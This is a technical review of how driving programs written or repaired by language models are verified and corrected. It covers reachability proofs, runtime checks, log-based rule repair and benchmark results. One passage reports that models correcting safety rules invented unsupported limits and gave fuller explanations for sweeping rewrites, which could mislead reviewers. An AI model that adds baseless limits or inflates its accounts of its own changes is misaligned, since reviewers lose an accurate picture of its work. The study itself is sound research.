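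Prebet and colleagues first proved that a car is safe as long as it only takes actions from a permitted set, and then checked whether a particular controller ever leaves that set, instead of following the possible states step by step. In the worked example without braking, an action would be permitted if it leaves a gap of at least 25 metres at the next step. The KEEP branch starts with a gap of at least 30 metres and shortens it by 5, while the SLOW branch starts with at least 25 and leaves the gap unchanged. Both branches pass, so checking each one once proves the property for a drive of any length. Checking ADRD's trees in this way would be much easier than examining a neural network, provided someone had first proved that a permitted set is safe for several lanes of traffic.

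Prebet and colleagues also checked two neural networks trained in highway-env and found many unsafe decisions. They attributed some of these to mismatches between the simulator and the written specification of the driving task. A proof based on the specification would not necessarily hold in the simulator, let alone on a road.

### What VESPA proved

König and colleagues tested VESPA on CartPole and MountainCar. The trees were up to seven tests deep and came from reinforcement learning.

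On CartPole, a tree is safe if it keeps the pole within about 12 degrees of upright and the cart on its track. The researchers tried to prove that their trees would stay safe for 200 steps. They could prove safety for 63.8 steps on average before retraining the trees on violations, and for at least 92.7 afterwards. To find out how much the violations contributed, they also retrained the trees from ordinary starting states, which raised the average to at least 85.2. That took ten rounds, while retraining on violations reached the same level in two.

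None of the CartPole trees was proved safe for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so "at least 92.7" means the trees may be safe for longer than it could check. The retrained trees' average reward under the normal scoring also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, perhaps because the practice runs ended at 200 steps while the scored ones lasted 500.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to drive back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. A tree counts as "safe" here if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, so the proof is about completing the task rather than avoiding danger. None of the original trees passed. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that passed, compared with 46 when the retraining ignored the violations.

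The results also show that policies with good test scores can still be unsafe. König and colleagues selected six CartPole policies with near-maximal reward, including three trees they had extracted with VIPER. They could not verify any of the six as safe for 200 steps, and they could verify one for only 27. Some of the failed verifications could be false alarms, but the researchers found actual failures in two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure. All six policies were provably safe for ten steps, the length of Bastani and colleagues' original CartPole proof.

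CartPole and MountainCar are small control problems, with four variables and two, and engineers know the exact equations of motion for both. No language model wrote the trees. VESPA shows that proofs about decision trees can work and can guide repairs, but it is not evidence that ADRD's trees are safe or that anyone could currently prove them safe.

### Proofs about programs that language models wrote

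Researchers have since proved properties of controllers written by language models, though not for cars in traffic. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs to control a simulated steel mill, which squeezes a hot slab to the required thickness over several passes. As in ADRD, the model revised each program after seeing how it performed. An automatic audit then used Z3 to prove key safety properties for all 174 programs and tested other properties on examples. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

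These proofs covered the commands that the programs issued, not the resulting forces. Over 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while a simple hand-written program did so four times. The best program also stalled under unfamiliar conditions, a problem that neither the proofs nor the scores used during development had revealed. Siboni and colleagues concluded that the properties must also require progress. Driving rules need the same requirement, since a car that never moves, like the one LangProp's first program produced, satisfies a rule against hitting the vehicle ahead.

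Verification can also help repair a program. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the numerical weights of a small neural network, and a program called Storm calculates the exact probability that the network meets a stated requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and tries again. In one run, further training raised the network's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again.

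A verifier could likewise send ADRD's Summarizer a scene in which the tree can crash, but it would need to handle ADRD's code and have a good model of the traffic.

### Why driving is harder

The number of variables is the most immediate obstacle. Describing a car and its seven nearest neighbours by two coordinates, two velocities and a heading each takes 40 variables. Cutting each variable's range in half would produce about a trillion boxes. VESPA would not need all of them, because it cuts only where the tree has a threshold, but it ran out of memory with four variables. ADRD's reported depth of 34 is also far greater than the seven levels in VESPA's trees. Engineers can simplify the problem by considering one nearby vehicle at a time, as Prebet and colleagues did, but they must then show that the separate proofs still hold when several vehicles restrict the car at once.

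Other road users are difficult to model because nobody has equations for what they will do. If the model allows anything physically possible, a crash is possible from almost every state, since a driver in the next lane could swerve into the car at any moment. Someone therefore has to choose which behavior to rule out, for example by assuming that people drive sensibly, and the proof doesn't apply when a road user does something that was ruled out.

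Perception errors also weaken the proof, because the tree acts on measured values while safety depends on the real ones. In the worked example without braking, suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres. A real gap of 28 metres may then read as 30, so the tree returns KEEP and the gap shrinks to 23. A proof can cover every reading the sensor might give, but the guaranteed minimum gap would be 23 metres instead of 25. It can cover a vehicle that the sensor misses entirely only if the model includes that possibility, and few driving policies would then pass.

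ADRD's code causes further trouble because it is ordinary Python rather than a strict decision tree. VESPA relies on each test comparing one variable with a fixed number, but driving rules often use calculated quantities. For a closing vehicle, a time to collision below three seconds means that

$$\text{gap} < 3 \times \text{closing speed}$$

On a graph of gap against closing speed, this boundary is a sloping line, which can't divide a box exactly into smaller boxes. Stopping distance is worse because it depends on the square of the speed, so its boundary is a curve. Designers can treat such a quantity as an extra variable with its own threshold. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for simple motorway scenarios, where the trees can test how much distance would remain before a violation if the car sped up or slowed down. This helps keep most of the trees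 small, but a verifier still has to work out how the calculated quantity changes from one step to the next.

A Python program can also store information between decisions, for example to avoid changing lanes twice within five seconds. It can then respond differently to the same traffic, so the verifier must treat the stored values as part of the state, which adds variables. ADRD's `on_step` function receives only the current observation, but Zeng and colleagues do not mention stopping the model from writing code that stores values elsewhere.

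Vehicle software has these problems even when people write it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which examines part of an open-source driving system, notes that few researchers have applied formal verification to the controller code of practical systems. Code from language models may be even harder to verify. In preliminary experiments for *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), a verifier proved that the reference version of one vehicle module worked as specified, but could not prove this for the versions that language models generated.

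### SanDRA: checking each decision on the road

Many of these difficulties come from trying to cover every situation before the car sets off. SanDRA (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) instead checks each decision during the drive. A language model reasons about the current scene and ranks three combinations of a speed action and a lane action, such as slowing down while staying in lane. SanDRA checks them in order and carries out the first that passes.

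The check begins by translating the words into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "Accelerate", for instance, becomes a requirement that acceleration stays above 0.2 metres per second squared throughout the planning period. SanDRA then calculates all the positions and speeds that the car could reach while obeying the requirement, and removes those that overlap with space another vehicle might occupy. If any states remain at every step, the action passes. In symbols, for an action $\varphi$ and a planning period of $h$ steps,

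$$\mathcal{R}_k(\varphi) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } k \in \{0, \dots, h\}$$

In one test, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second after its user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. SanDRA rejected this because, after 2.4 seconds, every position the car could reach would be inside the space that the vehicle ahead was expected to occupy. It also rejected the second suggestion, changing lanes at the same speed, but accepted the third, slowing down in the same lane.

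When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the check, even the third suggestion failed. One of these rules requires enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. For a car at speed $v$, with reaction time $t_d$ and maximum braking $b$, behind a vehicle at speed $v_o$ that can brake at $b_o$, this distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o} + v\,t_d$$

In the worked example, both cars ended up travelling at 25 metres per second. If the following car can brake at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.4-second delay, and the car ahead can brake at 10, the required gap is about 31 metres. The example's tree slows the car only when the gap falls below 30 metres, which is too late.

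If no suggestion passes, or the language model doesn't reply in time, SanDRA uses a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill. It calculates this plan in parallel with the checks. A car that always has such a plan can stay safe beyond the few seconds that each check covers, as long as other drivers behave within the assumed limits.

### How much depends on predicting other drivers

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu in highway-env. They predicted other vehicles' movements in two ways. One assumed constant speed and gave each vehicle a single most likely path, and the other covered every movement possible within set limits. The table shows the share of runs without a collision when the check left out traffic rules.

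| System | 4 lanes, density 2 | 4 lanes, density 3 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| SanDRA, all movements within limits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When SanDRA checked only the most likely paths, it crashed in five of 30 runs in the first setting, compared with two for DiLu. This check has the same weakness as the worked proof, since it assumes that the vehicle ahead won't brake. REINS also relies on predicted trajectories for its checks. When SanDRA allowed for every movement within the limits, it had no collisions, and in the first setting the car travelled almost as far as with DiLu.

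The perfect scores come from runs of only six seconds, or 30 decisions at five per second. SanDRA's fail-safe action could also brake harder than highway-env's normal SLOWER command, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether DiLu could do the same, so part of the improvement may come from harder braking.

Adding the traffic rules made the car much more cautious. It used the fail-safe action in about a quarter of its decisions, and in the first setting the average distance fell from 114 metres to 86. One reason is that most highway-env scenarios begin with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first. This would also be a problem for a proof about ADRD, because no tree can be proved safe if no policy could meet the safety requirement from some of the starting states.

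### What each guarantee covers

VESPA and SanDRA both calculate reachable states, but they set different safety requirements. A decision tree gives one command in each state, so VESPA requires every state the tree could lead to within the chosen number of steps to be safe. An action such as "slow down in this lane" can be carried out in many ways. SanDRA requires only that at least one of them avoids a collision, and another component then has to find that way.

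VESPA's enlarged boxes can make it reject a safe tree but never accept an unsafe one. Over-approximation has the opposite effect in SanDRA, where an action could pass even though no drivable path exists, because the enlarged sets may contain states that the real car can't reach. SanDRA's guarantee therefore also depends on finding an actual path or having the fail-safe plan ready.

| | VESPA (König and colleagues) | SanDRA (Lin and colleagues) |
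|---|---|---|
| What it checks | A whole decision tree | One proposed action at a time |
| When | Before use | During the drive |
| Where the guarantee applies | All permitted starting states | The current scene |
| How far ahead | Up to 200 steps in the tests | A few seconds, extended by the fail-safe plan |
| If the check fails | Retrain the tree | Try the next action, then the fail-safe plan |

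Engineers who verify a policy in advance can find where it fails while they can still correct it, and the car needs no further checks while driving. Checking during the drive only has to consider the traffic present, so it can handle many more vehicles, and it also works for policies that can't be verified as a whole. But engineers won't know beforehand how often the car will have to fall back on emergency braking, which can itself be dangerous in fast traffic. Both methods can miss a collision if the sensors fail to detect a vehicle.

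Proofs in advance are also possible for language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking a model for its action in every state it could reach in a small task, then checking the complete set of answers. Waiting for the model to respond took most of the time, which would make this impractical for the vast number of states on a road. A pre-compiled program has an advantage here because it answers almost instantly, even if the number of states is still too large.

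SanDRA's check does not depend on the language model, either. It took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without consulting a model was also faster than waiting for a model's response. The model is there to choose sensibly among the safe actions, which a decision tree could also do. ADRD could propose a command in under a microsecond, and a check like SanDRA's could approve it well within the second available for each decision. Lin and colleagues did not test this combination, and it would need a fail-safe action that can brake, which ADRD's test setting did not provide.

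## Adding rules to an existing driving system: FixDrive and ROSE-Drive

ADRD's language model has to write rules for every driving decision, including those that existing systems already make well. Keeping a working system and correcting only its mistakes is a smaller job. FixDrive and ROSE-Drive both do this, using language models to analyze records of earlier drives. FixDrive adds short rules that change the settings of a conventional planner. ROSE-Drive surrounds a neural network with driving code, which coding agents revise between versions. Both systems make these changes offline, so the work can take minutes or days without delaying a car.

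### Finding the near miss

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds rules to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planner follows hand-written logic with adjustable settings, such as the distance to keep from the vehicle ahead. FixDrive takes the log of a drive in which Apollo broke a requirement, such as a traffic law or a ban on collisions, and prompts GPT-4 Turbo to write a rule that would prevent the same violation.

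A log has about 100 time steps per second, which is too much to give to the model. FixDrive therefore picks out two moments, the violation and a near miss shortly before it. To find them, it measures how close the car is to breaking the requirement, using signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities. "The speed always stays below 60 km/h" is a typical statement. The robustness of a drive is the smallest margin by which it meets the requirement:

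$$\rho = \min_t\,(60 - v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the speed at time step $t$. A drive with a top speed of 50 km/h has a robustness of 10, and a value of zero or less counts as a violation.

Suppose a car starts from rest and gains 1 km/h at every step until it reaches 90. FixDrive calculates the robustness of the first step, then the first two, and so on. The value falls to 5 at step 55, which is the near miss if engineers set the near-miss threshold at 5, and to 0 at step 60, which is the violation.

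The method also covers requirements that combine conditions. When two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their margins, and when either is enough, it is the larger. One of FixDrive's requirements is that the car must not stand still for too long unless it has almost reached its destination. FixDrive can therefore repair the behaviour of a car that gets stuck, a failure that ADRD's collision reports would miss.

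### One rule from trigger to exit

GPT-4 Turbo receives a picture of each moment from Apollo's display, which shows nearby road users with their speeds, distances and predicted paths. A short text gives the weather, the broken requirement, the time between the pictures and Apollo's current settings. Successful repairs depend heavily on the pictures. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions, the share of suggested repairs that worked was 20% or less in seven of the eight test scenes.

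The model has to answer in μDrive, a small programming language that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) introduced in *μDrive* to let passengers set driving preferences. A fixed template forces the answer to be valid μDrive code. Sun and colleagues give the example of a rule for driving slowly through a junction:

| Part | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `entering_junction` | Consider the rule when the car enters a junction |
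| Conditions | `obstacle_distance_leq(20)` and `is_traffic_light(green)` | Apply it only if an obstacle is within 20 metres and the light is green |
| Action | `cruise_speed(30)` | Set Apollo's default speed to 30 km/h |
| Exit | `exiting_junction` | Stop applying the rule when the car leaves |

For example, suppose the car enters a junction at 45 km/h on a green light, 15 metres behind a van. The trigger occurs and both conditions hold, so μDrive activates the rule. Apollo makes a new plan about every tenth of a second, and the next one uses the lower speed. The rule remains active until the car leaves the junction, but Apollo still chooses the path and controls the steering and brakes. A person can read which setting the rule changes, but must understand Apollo's planner to predict exactly how the car will move.

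Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a rule activates only if its conditions hold when its trigger occurs. If the van is 25 metres ahead when the car enters, and the van then brakes, the gap falls below 20 metres too late to activate the rule. A rule with the trigger `always` avoids this problem.

Rules can also conflict. If an active rule has set the maximum speed to 40 km/h, μDrive will not activate another that sets it to 30, even though the second is more cautious. When two conflicting rules become applicable at the same moment, the language's definition does not specify which one takes effect. The behaviour of the whole set becomes harder to predict as rules are added, even if each one is easy to read.

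### How often the repairs worked

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight simulated scenes in which Apollo usually or always broke a requirement. They generated 20 repairs for each scene and tried every one in that same scene.

| What Apollo did wrong | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|
| Turned on a green light without yielding to traffic going straight | 30% |
| Turned left at a stop sign without yielding to oncoming traffic | 50% |
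| Set off and entered a junction on a yellow light | 45% |
| Entered a junction on a red light | 100% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane instead of changing lanes | 20% |
| Exceeded 30 km/h in fog or rain | 100% |
| Drove into a congested junction | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% |

On average, about half of the repairs worked. The two scenes with perfect results, a red light and a speed limit, both called for a simple response. Repairs succeeded least often where the car had to get past something in its way.

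The paper also reports a 100% pass rate for FixDrive in every scene, but this covers only repairs that had already succeeded. The researchers took the working repair that the model suggested most often and ran it repeatedly, because the simulator's results vary slightly between runs. The rate can't be fairly compared with that of REDriver, an earlier system that corrects Apollo's planned path during the drive, because REDriver's results were not preselected in this way. REDriver never passed in four of the scenes and passed in 60% to 100% of runs in the others.

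The advertised $0.08 per violation covers a single suggestion. If each suggestion works with probability $p$, engineers need $1/p$ attempts on average. In the hardest scene, where $p = 0.15$, that is about seven attempts at a total cost of roughly $0.50, which is still very cheap. The analysis took between 3.5 and 12 minutes per violation, within the 15-minute limit given by Sun and colleagues. Processing the log took most of that time and only has to be done once. Neither the cost nor the time includes the simulated drives needed to find out which suggestions work.

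Results also depended on the near-miss threshold. Sun and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 30, with up to ten suggestions per scene, and only 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenes. In the scene with the turn on green, thresholds below 10 gave a picture in which the car was already blocking the other traffic. At 20, the car had not yet begun to turn, so the picture showed no problem. Because the researchers chose 15 using the same eight scenes, it may work less well in other scenes. A threshold of 15 also means 15 km/h for a speed limit but 15 metres for a distance, and there is no obvious reason the same number should suit both.

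Some of the failures at other thresholds could be bad luck. If 15% of suggestions work, the chance that ten in a row fail is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%.

### What the repairs did to ordinary driving

A repair that solves one problem can cause others. For example, the repair for the turn on green requires Apollo to keep larger distances whenever a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, not only at junctions. It also includes a rule about where to stop at red lights, which has no clear connection to the incident.

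To check for side effects, Sun and colleagues applied the 22 different repair programs from the eight scenes to 269 ordinary scenarios supplied with Apollo. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The researchers blame the remaining accidents on other road users, who typically hit the car from behind after it had stopped at its destination. Average speeds were 10% to 14% higher and the car spent less time standing still, so the repairs did not avoid accidents just by slowing it down.

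Some of the lessons also carried over to new scenes. In several ordinary scenarios, Apollo had got stuck behind stationary vehicles because it pulled up too close to overtake, and a larger following distance solved the problem there too. But the researchers did not vary the eight original scenes, for example by changing the speed of the oncoming traffic, so it is unclear how well a repair handles a slightly different version of the incident that prompted it.

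### ROSE-Drive: a fixed network with revisable skills

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies offline revision to much more of the driving task. It builds on a neural network that already drives, and mainly uses two such networks. One, from *AutoMoT* (2026), combines scene understanding, decisions and planning in a single model. The other, from *SimLingo* (2025), drives using one forward-facing camera. Both networks are frozen, so their parameters never change.

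A library of skills surrounds the network. These are ordinary programs for four kinds of task: timing a merge or crossing, getting past an obstacle, obeying traffic rules, and following the route. The obstacle skill, for example, can work without identifying the object. It measures the object and the free road beside it, calculates a path around it, and checks for oncoming traffic before the car sets off.

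Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, proposes which task the car should carry out. It runs every five control steps, or every quarter of a second in the simulator. Its inputs are four recent camera images, a summary of the tracked objects and a list of possible interactions identified by simple geometric rules. Huang and colleagues trained it on recorded drives, with labels that the much larger GPT-6 had reviewed. ROSE-Drive therefore mixes pre-compilation with in-the-loop reasoning, because its skills are fixed programs but a model still evaluates the current scene.

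In one recorded case, a blockage forced the car to use the opposite lane. The vision-language model proposed passing the obstacle, and the skill waited for oncoming traffic to pass before pulling out. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, the model stopped proposing the task, although the car was still 2.63 metres out of position. The skill kept control until the car was back in its lane, then handed control back to the driving network.

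A skill can also take over only part of the driving. During one merge, the network steered well but output full braking, so the skill kept the network's steering and supplied its own acceleration. A separate safety filter checks the combined command before the car carries it out.

Between versions, coding agents read the execution records, look for the cause of a failure, change the code and test the result. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, the code could overlook a pedestrian near the exit of a turn who was not in the direction the car was facing, so the revision made it check along the car's planned path. In another, a vehicle partly blocked the lane just before a junction, and the skill for crossing the junction could take control first and prevent the obstacle skill from acting. The revised code makes the junction skill wait if there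 is room to pass the vehicle before the junction. The agents assisted the researchers, and the paper does not separate the agents' contributions from the researchers'.

### How much the revisions helped

Huang and colleagues developed three versions of the system using AutoMoT and two sets of CARLA test routes, Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive. They kept a third set, Longest6, with 36 routes of one to two kilometres, for testing only. The driving score combines progress and violations, as in LangProp's tests.

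| Measure | Network alone | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score with AutoMoT | 25 | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Driving score with SimLingo | 22 | 36 | 39 | 47 |
| Share of route completed with AutoMoT | 70% | 71% | 83% | 91% |
| Share of route completed with SimLingo | 70% | 73% | 80% | 84% |

Both scores more than doubled on routes the coding agents had not used. The SimLingo results are especially encouraging because the researchers had developed the skills with a different network.

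The first step includes the effect of building the whole system, with its skills, controllers and vision-language model. SimLingo also gained information from lidar, a laser sensor that the network itself does not use. From Stage 1 onwards, the sensors and all learned parameters stayed the same. The later increases, 16 points for AutoMoT and 11 for SimLingo, therefore better measure the effect of revising the code.

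Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) warn in *LEAD* that on long routes a car can sometimes score higher by stopping early, before it commits more violations. This does not explain ROSE-Drive's gains, since the car also drove further. Nguyen and colleagues scored 62 on Longest6, compared with ROSE-Drive's 52, by improving the training data and design of a neural network that also used radar. A hand-written driver with exact information from the simulator scored 73.

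The results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, are less consistent. On the routes used to develop Stage 1, AutoMoT's success rate rose from 45% to 91%. On the remaining routes it stayed at 93%, but there was little room for improvement because the developers had concentrated on routes where AutoMoT did poorly. The researchers developed Stage 2 on a newer edition of Bench2Drive, where it raised the success rate on held-out routes from 73% to 95%.

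### Which part of the gain comes from rules

To separate the contributions, Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the final system and drove 62 Bench2Drive routes once with each variant.

| Variant | Successful routes out of 62 |
|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| AutoMoT with extra perception and the safety filter | 41 |
| Skills added, with decision trees choosing the task | 50 |
| Full system, with the vision-language model choosing the task | 60 |
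| Full system, but with a rule-based planner instead of AutoMoT | 27 |

Explicit rules account for roughly half of the improvement. The filter and perception added two successes, and the skills added nine more when fixed decision trees chose between them. Letting the vision-language model choose instead added the last ten. This division is approximate because the parts depend on each other, so adding them in another order could change the result. The researchers also picked 18 of the routes because AutoMoT drove them badly, which leaves more room for improvement than on typical routes.

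The rules were useful only in combination with the driving network. When a rule-based planner replaced the network, the system succeeded on fewer routes than AutoMoT did alone, even though it still had the skills and the vision-language model.

The decision-tree variant also gives a rare estimate of what a system loses when fixed tests replace a vision-language model, in this case ten routes out of 62. It is a rough guide to how ADRD's approach would compare, because Huang and colleagues fitted shallow trees to recorded drives, whereas ADRD has a language model write and repair its rules. The vision-language model also had camera images, while the trees worked from possible interactions that the perception system had already identified, so some of the loss may come from missing information rather than poorer judgement.

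Keeping a model in the loop slows some responses. When the system ran with AutoMoT, the slowest tenth of control steps took 340 milliseconds or more, compared with 180 for AutoMoT alone, partly because of the vision-language model. The median delay still fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds, because the system could reuse earlier plans or rely on its skills in 71.5% of steps.

### When a model's correction is wrong

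Language models can write a corrected rule that fits all the evidence they receive but is still a bad rule. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, using rules that predict whether a simulated car will stay in its lane. These rules judge test runs and do not control the car, but revising them is similar to revising driving rules.

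The researchers began with a rule that disagreed with the outcome of 27 out of 198 simulated runs. They asked eight language model variants, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to correct it within a fixed grammar. All eight produced a rule that matched every run. However, the researchers had used the same 198 runs for the correction, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how the rules would perform in new situations.

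Expert reviewers scored the models' rules very differently. They gave GPT-5 Thinking the top score of 1.0 for using only conditions that the stated operating limits supported, and 0.9 for keeping its changes small. DeepSeek's DeepThinking variant scored 0.5 and 0.3. It also wrapped its rule in extra brackets, which broke the required format.

The models often added limits that looked cautious but had no basis. One model changed a rule so that a variable that only had to be above 0 now had to be between 0 and 8. In a driving program, an invented limit like this could make the car brake for no reason, or switch off a necessary rule as soon as the value passed 8. Models that rewrote more of the rule also tended to give fuller explanations, so a reviewer who relied on the explanation might trust a sweeping rewrite more than a small, sound correction.

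The paper's worked example has a related problem. A rule predicts that a run will pass if the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. One run fails at 4.2 units and another passes at 4.0, so the model lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule agrees with both runs, but it still predicts a pass when the vehicle ahead is almost touching the car. Two runs at such similar distances were not enough to show that the rule might be the wrong way round.

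Software repair has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 812 repairs that three language models made to faulty programs, and found errors in 72.7% of them. Many of the faulty repairs failed the programs' tests, but some passed every test. The most common error, in 45.9% of the faulty repairs, was misidentifying the cause of the bug. ADRD's Summarizer and ROSE-Drive's coding agents both have to make this kind of diagnosis.

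FixDrive's template prevents errors of format but not of judgement. μDrive includes commands that tell the car to ignore traffic signs or not to slow down for obstacles, and a rule that uses them can still be valid code. Engineers could remove such commands from the template before asking a model for repairs. ROSE-Drive guards against a different risk, that a revision will make the car drive worse elsewhere, by also testing revisions on routes that the car already handled well.

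### The first encounter with a new problem

Offline revision restores some of the adaptability that a frozen rule set lacks. A failure in one car can lead to a correction for every car that runs the same software, and a model can take as long as it needs to diagnose the failure. But FixDrive needs several minutes to analyse a log, and engineers then have to test the repair and send it out. Until the repair arrives, any car that meets the same problem has to rely on its existing rules, as the first car did. Adding rules during deployment, as Cui and colleagues do in REINS, shortens this delay.

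*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) helps to show how much the first encounter matters. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a familiar situation, and the other changes a single feature, for instance by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or blocking the road completely. On average, the success rates of seven learned driving systems were 22.8% lower on the changed routes.

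Huang and colleagues first tested Stage 2 of ROSE-Drive on Fail2Drive without revising it for these scenes. They then used some of the routes to develop Stage 3. The table gives success rates across all 200 routes.

| Network | Alone | Before revision for Fail2Drive | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64% | 82% | 89% |
| SimLingo | 67% | 80% | 92% |

Existing skills handled many of the new scenes, probably because they work from an object's measured size and movement. With AutoMoT, the system failed on 36 of the 200 routes before revision and on 22 afterwards. The result before revision is the fairer test, because Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenes, and using them to revise code has a similar effect. Half of the routes are familiar situations, so the figures understate how hard the new ones were.

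People can also write rules for such scenes once they know about them. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a hand-written driving program to cover the changed routes, and it succeeded on 95% of them. It had exact information about its surroundings, which a real car would not have.

FixDrive cannot fix some problems even after the car has encountered them. Its pictures come from Apollo's display, so if Apollo failed to detect a mattress on the road, the model studying the incident would not see it either. A repair also has to use the triggers and conditions that μDrive provides. If none of them distinguishes a police officer directing traffic from any other pedestrian, the model cannot write a rule for following the officer's signals until engineers add a trigger or condition that does.

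## How fixed rules fare in routine and rare traffic: nuPlan and interPlan

Fixed rules can work very well in ordinary traffic. In 2023, a hand-written planner called PDM-Closed outscored every neural network it was compared with in a test built from recordings of real driving. A year later, it failed at all ten accident sites in a harder version of that test. These results bear on what any fixed program can and can't handle, but they don't show how well language models write rules, because people wrote PDM-Closed.

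### A planner with 15 options

nuPlan combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. Each closed-loop test lasts 15 seconds and begins from a recorded scene. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or, in "reactive" tests, respond to the car. The planner receives a detailed map and everyone's exact position and speed. Its score, from 0 to 100, depends on progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. Serious failures, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, usually reduce the score to zero.

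Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed to repeat these steps throughout the drive:

1. Follow the centre line of the lanes on the route.
2. Assume that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. Draw up 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the limit, with three positions: on the centre line, or a metre to either side.
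4. Simulate each proposal for four seconds and score it for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
5. Carry out the best one, unless it would lead to a collision within two seconds. In that case, brake hard.

Within each proposal, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000, sets the acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr]$$

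Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. The engineers choose the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term equals 1 and the car can't accelerate.

Unlike ADRD's decision tree, PDM-Closed simulates several futures before choosing what to do. Its rules are just as fixed, though, since nothing that happens on the road changes them.

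On 1,118 test scenes, it scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner scored 72 and 73, and IDM alone scored 77 and 76. The crude assumption about other road users lowered the score only slightly. When *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) replaced that assumption with the road users' actual future movements, the score in replayed traffic rose from 92.84 to 93.80.

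A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its neural network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller does not use that part, so the car drove exactly as it would have under the rules alone. The hybrid included the network because the challenge also gave credit for predicting what a human driver would do.

PDM-Closed had an advantage on nuPlan because it chooses paths using a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own. It can't change lanes, and it could score 92 only because nuPlan's scenes seldom require a lane change.

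### Building rarer scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first looked for difficult scenes within nuPlan by examining the 51 test scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty had simulation faults, such as starting the car too close to an obstacle. In eight more, other vehicles behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light, and in 13 the planner made basic errors in undemanding scenes. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, and the researchers also traced many of these to unrealistic behaviour by the simulated road users.

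The interPlan benchmark uses nuPlan scenes with added traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars or jaywalking pedestrians, or with the route changed so that the car has to change lanes. It has eight types of scene, with ten scenes of each type. The planners had no training on these scenes. A car that stays stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

| Scene type | PDM-Closed | DTPP (learned) | PDM-Closed with Llama-7B | PDM-Closed with GPT-3.5 |
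|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 27 | 52 |
| Accident site | 0 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 48 | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 74 | 10 | 93 | 25 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 28 | 9 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 40 | 81 | 76 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 36 | 48 | 34 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 34 | 80 | 69 |
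| All scenes | 42 | 25 | 53 | 40 |

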